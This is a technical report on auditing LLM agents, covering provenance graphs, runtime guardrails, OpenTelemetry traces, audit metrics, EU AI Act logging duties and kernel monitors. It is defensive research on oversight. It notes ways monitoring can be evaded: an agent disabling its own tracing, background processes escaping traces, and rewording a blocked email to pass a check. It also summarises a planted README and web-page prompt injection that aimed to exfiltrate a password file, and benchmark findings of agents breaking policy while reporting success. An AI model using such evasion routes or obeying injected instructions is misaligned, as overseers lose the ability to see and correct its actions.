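# Holding LLM agents accountable for how they act: provenance records, runtime guardrails, observability, and whether similarity checks measure meaning

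## What an agent does during a run and what accountability for it means

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses each next step towards completing a task. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, query a database, run a shell command or make a payment. Some tools change things outside the conversation, so an agent can take improper actions that do not appear in its final message. Organisations that deploy agents therefore need to find out afterwards what an agent did, whether the rules allowed it, and who is responsible. Work on this problem draws on computer security, the monitoring of large software systems and older research into where data comes from.

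### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message, which returns control to the user, or outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a function, with a name, arguments and an identifier. The harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt under the same identifier, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. A run, which covers everything from the user's request to the last action, can include hundreds of tool calls.

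Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to work from. The company's rules, a stranger's email and the contents of a database all go into the same sequence. Codex does attach roles to messages, so that a developer's instruction carries more weight than a user's. But when a number appears in the arguments of the next tool call, no label shows which earlier item it came from.

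The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the full history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. In an early version, the model wrote a plain summary, while the current version's list includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes from one run for use in later ones. In both cases, the agent may base its later steps on a rewritten version of what it first read.

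### A refund, step by step

Take a refund agent at an online shop. The example is invented, figures included. The agent works under one standing instruction, "Do not issue refunds over 200 euros without approval", and it handles a complaint in five tool calls:

1. `read_email` returns a customer's message. The lamp in order 4471 arrived broken, and she wants her 180 euros back.
2. `lookup_order`, with the order number, returns the order record: one lamp, 180 euros, paid and delivered.
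3. `issue_refund`, with the order number and the amount 180, returns a confirmation from the payment system.
4. `send_reply` sends the customer a message that 180 euros are on their way.
5. `save_memory` stores a summary: order 4471, lamp broken on arrival, 180 euros refunded.

The amount matches the order and is under the limit, and the reply is true. But the figure 180 appeared in both the customer's email and the order, and the reply, the final state of the shop's accounts and the list of five calls don't show which one the agent copied. If it copied the email, the agent pays customers whatever they ask for, up to 200 euros, and the shop will learn this when somebody with a 180-euro order asks for 195. One way to check is to run the agent again, several times, on an email that asks for 195 euros and see what it pays.

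The recorded events of a run make up its trace. A common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data from running software. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* builds a trace from spans. Each span is one unit of work with a name, a start and end time, a set of attributes and the identifier of its parent span. The refund run could have one root span for the whole run and five child spans. The third child span would have the amount among its attributes if the developers chose to record it. The parent field shows that the refund happened inside this run, but not where the 180 came from.

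Provenance is the set of recorded relations that lead from a value, a claim or an action back to its origin. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph. Its nodes are artifacts, such as the email and the order record, and steps, such as the lookup and the refund. Typed links connect them. The survey distinguishes evidential support from influence, because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. Order in time counts as neither, since the agent may have ignored what the lookup returned even though the lookup came just before the refund.

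A record of this kind helps after the run. A guardrail is a check that can allow, block or escalate an action while the agent is running. The shop could add one that holds any `issue_refund` call above 200 euros until a person approves it, but refunds of 180 and 195 euros would both go through. A monitor reads traces and raises alerts without necessarily blocking anything. If it compared each refund with the order total, it would flag the 195 euro refund, though perhaps only after the money had been sent.

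Such checks can miss bad cases or flag good ones, so judging them takes two numbers. The catch rate, often called recall, is the share of bad cases that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a check that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

### Correct results from faulty runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides a simulated support desk for measuring this. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, and each faulty run was made by a single edit to a correct run. In one type of fault, the agent issues the refund without the required eligibility check. The payment function still pays, as a real one would, and the customer gets exactly the same reply as in the correct run.

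Mohammadi then gave the runs to LLM judges, language models asked to decide whether a run was faulty. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because it saw the same text in the correct originals of those runs and flagged them exactly as often. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it was poor at checking the reply itself, and flagged only 18% of the runs in which the agent had invented a promise to the customer.

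When faults are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the reply-only judge would, at its measured rates, flag about 31 of them and about 314 correct runs. Only about one alert in eleven would be real, and most support teams would soon stop reading the alerts.

Mohammadi planted the faults, so the experiment cannot show how often agents commit them unprompted. Two other studies give evidence on this, and their figures differ widely. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected runs of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on function-calling tasks with six different underlying models. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the task's own check, 2,904, or 9.33%, were still labeled as having an anomaly in the process, such as writing to an outside system too early or continuing after an error. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 280 of 300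 sampled runs. The 6.7% disagreement is large relative to the 9.33% anomaly rate, so that rate is approximate.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three agents on simulated retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written company policy while talking to a user. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a success rate of 0.68, ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking at 0.61. When runs with violations no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 0.16 and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 0.27. GPT-5 scored the runs and was also one of the three agents tested, so the results call for some caution. The researchers rechecked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 89%.

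Much of the gap between 9% and 78% probably comes from what each team counted as a fault. Cao and colleagues disqualified a run if the agent misstated a policy, misread the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered, and an agent has many chances to make these mistakes in a long conversation under a written policy. Liu and colleagues used shorter definitions on tasks designed to test function calls. Neither rate will apply to a particular shop, which has to write down its own rules before it can measure how often its agent breaks them.

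### Accountability, auditability, auditing and observability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to establish what happened, whether that complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

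They use three terms that are easy to confuse. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability makes this possible, and a system has it if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is examining that evidence. In the refund example, the shop's staff do this when the month's refunds don't match its orders. Whether they succeed depends on auditability, in particular on whether someone arranged for the record to include the source of each amount.

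Observability is a related idea, but engineers want it mainly for troubleshooting. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as the ability to understand a system from outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. This requires the application to emit signals such as traces, metrics and logs. Nian and colleagues argue that observability is not enough for an audit. A dashboard can display prompts and tool names and still omit who approved an action, who called the agent, and whether anybody has edited the log since. They divide auditability into five dimensions, one of which is the integrity of the evidence.

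Their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition. Their supporting experiments all rely on tools they built themselves, so the evidence is less independent than one would like, as they acknowledge. The claim is also only that auditability is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, hold that accountability also requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, such as an internal review, a regulator or a court, and the possibility of consequences. A shop could keep flawless records of every refund and still have nobody with the authority to act on them.

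### Separate lines of work

The components of an accountable agent come from communities that were solving different problems. The standard vocabulary for provenance research is PROV, a data model that the web standards body W3C published in 2013. Many agent guardrails extend work from the 1970s on how information may flow through a secure computer system. Observability tools come from work on running distributed software, and those made for language models still mainly serve developers. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse as debugging aids, typically used within a single application. It also notes that OpenTelemetry can carry any metadata but does not define what it means for one party to act under another's authority.

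Different fields even use different names for the same thing. Wang and colleagues observe that people who study citations treat a retrieved passage as evidence, people who build retrieval systems treat it as context, and people who work on security treat it as a possible source of contamination. The customer's email about the lamp fits all three descriptions.

Their survey tries to put the lines of work into one framework. They started from 15 seed papers, followed citations backwards and forwards, and ended with 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 unrefereed preprints and 3 standards or specifications. They screened the papers jointly, with no independent second coder, and call the result a curated review rather than a systematic one. The preprints are concentrated in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and observability. They say conclusions about those areas warrant more caution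 than conclusions about whether cited sources support a claim, where the underlying work is refereed.

Wang and colleagues found that few systems combine fine-grained provenance with several uses at once, such as verifying claims, enforcing rules on actions and supporting an audit. Systems that check claims against sources mostly handle retrieved documents and final answers, and leave out tool calls and memory. Systems that restrict tool calls at runtime often cannot check a claim against its evidence. Part of the support for this finding is a table that lists only each system's main function, so it could not show a system that had several. They therefore claim only that integration is limited, not that it is completely absent, which fits their descriptions of the individual systems.

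Anyone who builds or judges such a pipeline now will probably be working with parts that other people designed for other purposes. The first question about each part is what it can establish. It may show only that a refund took place, or also that the amount came from the order record. The second is whether the number reported with it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, Mohammadi's reply-only judge had a catch rate of up to 76% on faults that it had no way of seeing.

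## Deciding which questions the record must answer

Nian and colleagues decide what to log by starting with the verdict an auditor will have to give and working back to the data, rather than starting with what the software already emits. The verdict has five parts: the action under audit, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from later changes.

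Each part needs its own condition, and the five conditions are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. A system can fail on one and do well on the others, but the conditions also build on each other. Nobody can check a policy against an action that the record leaves out, and the other four conditions are of little use if somebody could have edited the log.

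Nian and colleagues considered further conditions and rejected them. They treat the time needed to detect a violation as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a limit on collecting evidence. They don't prove that five conditions are enough, and the number follows from the verdict they chose.

A security investigator would choose different questions. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six: where a risk entered the system, how it developed during the run, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why the agent took the dangerous action, and what harm resulted. These are mostly about causes, while the five-part verdict is about compliance and responsibility. The first question covers whether the refund agent copied its 180 euros from the email or from the order. The five-part verdict covers this only if the shop has a rule about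 where amounts must come from.

Li and colleagues also rated the existing kinds of record against their six questions. Ordinary logs got partial marks on three questions and no marks on the other three, and tracing got partial marks on all six. Only Li and colleagues' own graph format got full marks on all six, but they did the rating themselves.

### Measuring a ten-event run

Nian and colleagues define metrics for each condition. A longer run of the refund agent, again invented along with its figures, shows how they work. A customer wants 260 euros back for a broken chair, but the limit is 200 euros.

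1. `read_email` returns the complaint.
2. `lookup_order` returns the order, with a total of 260 euros.
3. The agent calls `issue_refund` for 260 euros, and the guardrail blocks the call.
4. `request_approval` sends a request to the staff and returns "request sent".
5. An employee approves the refund in a separate staff tool.
6. `issue_refund` fails because the payment system doesn't respond.
7. `issue_refund` succeeds on the second try.
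8. `send_reply` tells the customer.
9. `save_memory` stores a summary.
10. `close_ticket` ends the case.

The shop's trace has one entry for each function that ran, so it lacks event 3, where the guardrail stopped the function from starting, and event 5, which happened in another program. The developers also don't store arguments or results for `read_email` and `send_reply`, to protect customers.

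**Action coverage** is the share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the record. If all ten events count as relevant and eight are recorded, action coverage is 0.8.

**Record fidelity** measures how much of each recorded step survives. For every step $s$ in the set $C$ of recorded steps, let $F(s)$ be the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and $\hat{F}(s)$ the fields that the record preserves. Then

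$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{|F(s)\cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F(s)|}$$

Suppose each step needs a tool name, arguments, result and time. Six entries have all four fields and two have only the name and time, so fidelity is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or 0.875. Coverage and fidelity measure different failures, so a log that has an entry for all ten steps but notes only that some tool ran has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

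**Lifecycle coverage** is the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify from the record. This run has five phases: the enquiry (events 1 and 2), the blocked attempt (3), the approval (4 and 5), the payment (6 and 7) and the closing steps. An auditor can identify four of them from the trace, so coverage is 0.8. Gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, here one step. Nian and colleagues give an example of why such a gap matters. A policy check blocked an agent's first email, and the agent then changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. If the record shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the policy.

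**The share of decidable policies** depends on the shop's rules. Say there are four:

- The agent must look up the order before it pays.
- A refund may not exceed the order total.
- Refunds over 200 euros need approval.
- The amount must come from the order record and not from the customer's email.

The trace settles the first two, so the share is 0.5.

**Attribution completeness** is the share of relevant steps for which the record gives the whole chain of responsibility, from the component that carried out the step back to whoever started the run. Suppose each entry names the tool, the agent and the customer. That completes the chain for six of the ten events, for a score of 6/10. The two payment calls fall short because the trace omits the employee who approved them, and events 3 and 5 have no entry.

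In this scheme, a run is auditable if every such metric and the strength of the record's protection reach thresholds that the deployer sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing those thresholds. A deployer should be careful with averages, because the shop's trace scores 0.8 or better on three metrics but lacks the one event that determines whether the refund was allowed.

Coverage is also hard to measure in practice, because it is the share of actual events that the record captures, and the record alone can't show how many events there were. The shop could find that total by scripting test runs whose events it knows in advance, or by comparing its trace with the payment provider's list of refunds. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system.

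### What one missing field does

The policies in this framework are structural, meaning that a program can check them from recorded fields. A check can show that the run complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell.

Nian and colleagues prove that the third outcome, undecidable, applies whenever a field the policy requires is missing from the record of every relevant step. By definition, a policy is decidable only if the relevant steps together supply all its required fields. They admit that the result isn't deep, but it is easy to overlook that logging more events won't make the policy decidable if the field is still missing from all of them.

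For example, the shop requires approval for refunds over 200 euros, and the trace contains a refund payment of 260 euros with no approver field. An employee may have approved the refund, or nobody may have answered the request and a fault in the guardrail let the later calls through. Both cases leave the same eight entries, so the auditor can neither confirm nor refute a violation. Logging ten thousand more such refunds in the same way would only add more undecidable cases.

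Adding the field also makes an empty field meaningful. If every approval has to fill it in, an empty field on a 260 euro payment is evidence of a violation, which a missing approval would not be if the record had no such field. Phases have the same problem, because lifecycle coverage alone can't distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the matter as open.

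The approver field needs more detail than a ticked box. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight, and calls for evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and the trigger for intervention. The shop's record should include the employee's identity, the time, and the order and amount approved. Without the amount, an approval for 210 euros could later seem to cover 260. The staff tool should write the entry, because an entry written by the agent would only be its claim to have had approval.

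Taken literally, the proposition is too strict for conditional rules. If a run's only refund was 180 euros, the amount alone shows that no approval was necessary, yet the approval rule would still be undecidable under the proposition. The shop can avoid this by requiring the field only for refunds above the limit.

A more serious limitation is that many rules are not structural. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. No list of fields can determine whether an agent has followed it. Several of the faults that Cao and colleagues counted, such as misreading what a customer wanted, are of this kind. The share of decidable policies covers only the rules that someone has written in checkable form, and a shop could raise it to 1.0 by deleting the difficult ones.

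### Security findings in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues claim that most deployed agent systems can't answer an auditor's questions with confidence. Part of their evidence is a scan of public code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanning tool, which reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running them. It looks for weaknesses such as tool functions that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations, passwords left in files, and permissions that are too broad.

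The scan covered OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. It produced 617 findings, and the scanner classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. Tool misuse accounted for 64% of the findings, and most of those were functions that accept whatever the model sends them.

Nian and colleagues use these security findings as a proxy, reasoning that a system which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This seems right for a flaw that lets an attacker run code, since the attacker might then alter the log. It is less convincing for tool misuse in general, because a refund function that accepts any amount can still record that amount accurately. The scan also can't show whether any of the six projects has an approver field.

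The scanner's three developers also co-authored the position paper. Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on their own benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, so 87% of its findings were correct. But they assembled the samples to contain vulnerabilities, and false alarms are likely to be more common in ordinary code. When Nian and colleagues scanned the OpenClaw assistant with a later version, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately grants its plugins wide permissions. Of the remaining 65, 31 were confirmed.

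Only 134 of the 617 findings in the six projects were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scanner also starts with a confidence of 0.90 for a finding inside a tool function and 0.55 for one elsewhere, which may explain some of the large share of tool misuse. The scan gives reason to worry about the security of public agent code, but assessing the code's records would require running the six projects and computing the metrics from their logs.

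### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

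Two other articles, 19 and 26, cover keeping the logs. Providers, which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, must keep the logs they control, a duty that *Obligations of providers and deployers* ties to Article 19. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, which use the system, must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other law, particularly on personal data, can override this requirement.

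None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

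The Omnibus did not change the wording of the logging articles, 12, 19 and 26. However, it lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Articles 12 and 19, where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office power over most systems made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and the Office can order such a company to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance.

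Article 12 is much less specific about content. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, which is close to an approver field. For all other high-risk systems, it gives the purposes of logging but not the required fields. It doesn't specify whether a blocked tool call, a note saved to memory or a handover between two agents counts as an event, and it doesn't require logs to be protected against editing. The limit to logs "under their control" is also a problem for agents, because the model, the tools and the approval system may belong to different companies, each with part of the record. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these articles, and those guidelines may fill some of the gaps.

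In the meantime, engineers have to interpret the text themselves. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* proposes a log of the model's inputs for tracing unwanted behaviour, and a run identifier for reconstructing how a model was produced. The identifier refers to a training run, so it wouldn't help anyone follow an agent through ten tool calls. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of tool calls and errors fall short of Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It holds that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading of the law isn't a ruling, but the missing approval in the refund run is a failure of this type.

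The refund agent would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III covers uses such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, which have little in common with customer refunds. The shop could then largely decide for itself what to record, within the limits of data protection law.

### Privacy, storage and proportion

Those limits apply to high-risk systems as well. The Omnibus states that EU law on personal data covers any personal data processed under the Act. The six-month minimum, which datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls a legal baseline for retention schedules, isn't permission to keep everything for six months. An agent's trace can contain customers' messages, addresses and complaints, and an approver field adds personal data about employees.

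Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashes (short fingerprints of a text) instead of the text itself. They do not show which of these methods leave enough information for an audit.

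Their proposition also works in reverse, so if no rule needs a field, the shop can drop it without making any rule undecidable. The four refund rules need the order number, two amounts, the order of events, the approver and the source of the amount, but not the text of the customer's email.

However, this only covers questions the shop thought of in advance. Suppose an email contained hidden instructions that made the agent overpay. An investigator would then ask where the risk entered, the first question on Li and colleagues' list, and would need the text the developers chose not to store. A reasonable compromise is to store message texts separately from the rest of the trace, restrict access to them more tightly, and delete them sooner. An incident discovered after the texts are deleted may then remain unexplained.

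Storage is easier to deal with. Codex and similar agents send the whole prompt to the model again at every step, so a log that saves each prompt in full stores the same text many times. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the full prompts total about 5 million tokens, but the new items total only 100,000. Storing each item once is enough to rebuild every prompt, provided the log also keeps any shortened history that replaced the original. Nian and colleagues respond to the objection about overhead mainly by measuring delay. They report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call for a firewall they built, which is little evidence about storage or privacy.

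Full records can also be out of proportion for an agent that does little harm when it fails. The AI Act reserves its logging duties for high-risk systems, and deployers can make the same choice when they set their own thresholds. Storing every prompt is hard to justify for an agent that only summarises public web pages. An approver field is much easier to justify, because it takes up a few bytes and shows whether a payment was allowed. Thorough records make the most sense for actions that move money, disclose data or can't be undone.

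### From question to field

| Question | Fields the record needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool name, arguments, result and time of each call, including blocked and failed calls |
| In what context? | Run identifier; start and end of each attempt, retry and approval |
| Did it comply? | Every field that a rule refers to, such as amount, order total, approver, and the time and scope of the approval |
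| Who was responsible? | Tool, agent, whoever started the run, and anyone who delegated or approved the step |
| Where did a value come from? | A link from the argument to the email, order record or other item that supplied it |
| Could it affect later runs? | What the agent wrote to memory, and which runs read it |
| What changed outside? | The external system's own confirmation, such as a payment number |
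| Has anyone altered the record? | A hash or signature that an auditor can check |

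## Recording a run: traces, gateways and the operating system

No single program holds all the fields in that table. The harness has the arguments of each tool call, the staff tool has the name of the employee who approved the refund, and only the operating system handles every process that a script starts. A deployer can capture events in the agent's own software, at a gateway between the agent and the model, or in the kernel (the core of the operating system).

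### Where to capture events

Developers usually record a run from within the agent's own software by using a library that wraps each model call and tool function in code that writes a span. The span can include anything the harness has at that moment, such as the prompt, the tool's arguments and the result, but not what the tool does internally. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command escapes this tracing, and that the wrapping code needs constant updates as agent frameworks change. The developers can switch the tracing off, and so could an agent with write access to its own configuration.

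A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its model traffic, and often its tool traffic. According to Snowflake, its Cortex AI Gateway, now in public preview, writes one span per model call. For tool calls, it records the identity behind the call and whether the call completed, failed or was denied by policy. Administrators control the logging, and developers only have to point their agent at the gateway.

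The gateway misses anything that takes another route. A shell command runs on the agent's own machine, so the gateway can record at most the model's request for it and the result that the harness puts in the next prompt. Snowflake's claim that "no client opts out" holds only if the company also blocks direct access to the model providers, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connects through environment variables that a developer with another API key could leave unset. A company can check for missing records by comparing its telemetry with its providers' bills. When Snowflake did this with its early telemetry, nearly 50% of the spending was "dark", meaning that it couldn't tie the cost to an engineer.

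The usual tool in the kernel is eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside Linux whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or writing to a file. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any it can't verify as safe.

Kernel capture covers programs whose developers never added tracing. However, a record that process 1002 wrote to a file doesn't show which request led to the write. Kernel capture also records only what happens on the local machine, so the refund agent's payment would appear only as an encrypted connection to the payment provider. It is therefore more useful for a coding agent, which runs many commands, than for the refund agent.

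Switching off the monitor takes administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues call this boundary tamper-proof, which is true only while the agent lacks those rights. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the kernel and the privileged program that loads the monitor can be trusted.

### OpenTelemetry's names for model and tool calls

Auditors can search traces from different programs more easily if the programs use the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for model calls. The span's name combines the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4`. The operation and provider attributes are mandatory, as is `error.type` if the call fails. Other attributes hold the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts and the reason the model stopped.

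Recording prompts and responses is opt-in. They contain the model's tool calls and the tools' results, so a model-call span can follow the conventions in full without including the model's tool call for a 180-euro refund.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an `invoke_agent` span, which holds the agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier. A tool execution gets an `execute_tool` span, and version 1.41 of the conventions requires the span name to include the tool's name, as Greptime (2026) reports.

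The names may still change, since the conventions have the status "Development". In May 2026, Greptime found no public timetable for making the conventions stable. OpenTelemetry's page *Moved* now redirects readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

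Libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep emitting the old names unless the user opts into the new ones, so a company's trace store can contain both. For example, the online survey *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* lists the attribute `gen_ai.system`, while OpenTelemetry's later text uses `gen_ai.provider.name` to identify the provider. A search for one name won't find spans that use the other, so a deployer should pin a version and record it with each trace.

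OpenInference is a second vocabulary, which the company Arize developed for its Phoenix platform. It sorts spans into kinds such as LLM, AGENT, TOOL and RETRIEVER. OpenInference spans work with any storage system that accepts OpenTelemetry data, so a company can collect spans from both vocabularies in one place. But a check written for `execute_tool` spans will miss TOOL spans until somebody translates one vocabulary into the other.

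### A trace of the chair refund

The shop's earlier trace of the 260 euro refund lacked the blocked call and the approval. The table below shows the middle of the same run with both included. The details are again invented, and the table includes only one of the model calls.

| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0–905 | Agent version, conversation identifier |
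| s2 | s1 | `chat model-x` | 3–5 | Model requests `issue_refund`, order 4502, 260 euros, call c3 |
| s3 | s1 | `guardrail_check` | 5 | Call c3 blocked, over 200 euros |
| s4 | s1 | `execute_tool request_approval` | 7–8 | Order 4502, 260 euros, "request sent" |
| s5 | s4 | `approval` | 840 | Employee 17 approves 260 euros for order 4502 |
| s6 | s1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 845–875 | 260 euros, attempt 1, `error.type` is `timeout` |
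| s7 | s1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 880–881 | 260 euros, attempt 2, retry of s6, payment number |

OpenTelemetry's agent page lists eight standard operation names, but none covers a guardrail's decision or a person's approval, so the shop has to invent `guardrail_check` and `approval`. It also has to invent its own fields for attempts and retries.

The staff tool writes s5, and it can name s4 as the parent only if the approval request included the identifiers of both the trace and s4. Engineers call this context propagation. Without it, the approval starts a separate trace, and an auditor has to match the two traces by order number and time.

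Retries need separate spans because a payment can go through even if the request times out. The payment system may have paid at s6 without sending a response, in which case s7 paid the customer a second time. If the harness had merged both attempts into one successful span, nobody would have a reason to check for a double payment. A fallback, where the harness switches to another model after a failure, also needs its own event, with both model names and the cause, because the agent may behave differently afterwards.

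### What happens after a tool returns

Suppose the shop also gives its agent a tool that runs a script to export the month's refunds. The script starts a second process in the background and exits, and the tool returns "done" after 0.2 seconds. Ten seconds later, the background process writes customers' addresses to a shared folder. The application trace contains the command and the word "done", but not the write, because it happened after the span had closed and in a process without tracing code.

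Cui and colleagues staged a similar case. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read the file. They traced the agent with Langfuse, an application-level platform, and the trace contained the events inside the agent but not the later read. They don't consider this a flaw in Langfuse, since it can connect programs that pass on a trace identifier, which a renamed file does not carry.

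Their monitor, Agent-Warden, follows marks instead. The agent's process starts with a mark. A process passes its mark on to every process it starts and every file it writes, a marked file passes it on to any process that reads it, and a process that ends passes it back to its parent. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be a row of zeros and ones with a one for each marked process or file. Let $C^{(t)}$ be a matrix with a single one, in the row of the event's source and the column of its target. Then

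$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus. When the marked script writes a file, the file's entry changes from 0 to 1, and the $\lor$ ("or") keeps all existing marks.

Because this formula never removes a mark, marks can spread too far. A backup program that reads one marked file becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards, even if that file contains none of the agent's data. A mark therefore gives an investigator a lead but doesn't prove that data moved. Agent-Warden can also miss real connections, because it doesn't yet follow network traffic, pipes between programs or files that a program maps into memory. Its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts.

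Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts or model traffic, so it can't link a file to the request that led to it. AgentSight tries to make this link with eBPF probes. Some attach to encryption libraries such as OpenSSL and copy the decrypted model traffic, while others record new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then joins the two streams using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a filename, address or command from the response reappears in the system call. The shop's background write would fall outside the time window, but descent from the agent would still connect it. A second language model then checks whether the joined trace looks suspicious.

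Zheng and colleagues tested this on a planted attack, in which a project's README file sent a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions to upload the machine's password file. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the attack with high confidence. But the test covered only this case and no harmless runs, so it doesn't establish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships". This claim is too strong because if two agents ran the same command at the same moment, each command could match the other agent's model response on time and arguments.

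Wong and Chen (2026) are more cautious about this step in *ExecWeave*. ExecWeave keeps reports from the agent's software separate from evidence from the operating system, because a model's request for a command doesn't prove that the command ran. An optional matcher can connect the two by searching for compatible processes in a window of at most three seconds after the request. It adds a link, labeled as inferred and non-causal, only if it finds exactly one.

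This rule fails when the collector misses the true process and one wrong candidate remains. Wong and Chen constructed such a case, and the matcher produced a false link. Such misses are likely with their portable collector because it takes snapshots at intervals instead of using eBPF. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 child processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds. With one every 500 milliseconds, it caught none. ExecWeave also has a Linux collector that traces system calls directly, but Wong and Chen did not include it in their controlled comparison.

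### What system-level capture costs

The published overheads range from almost nothing to a fivefold increase in running time, mostly because the teams measured different things. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three developer tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight, an average of 2.9%. The agent probably spends much of each task waiting for the model, when there is little to monitor.

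Cui and colleagues instead repeated a fixed sequence of process and file operations 1,000 times. On an ARM machine, both versions of Agent-Warden added 3.5% to the total time. On a faster desktop processor, the two versions added 0.2% and 1.1%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points, so either figure could be noise. The loop imitates an agent's system activity but not its pauses.

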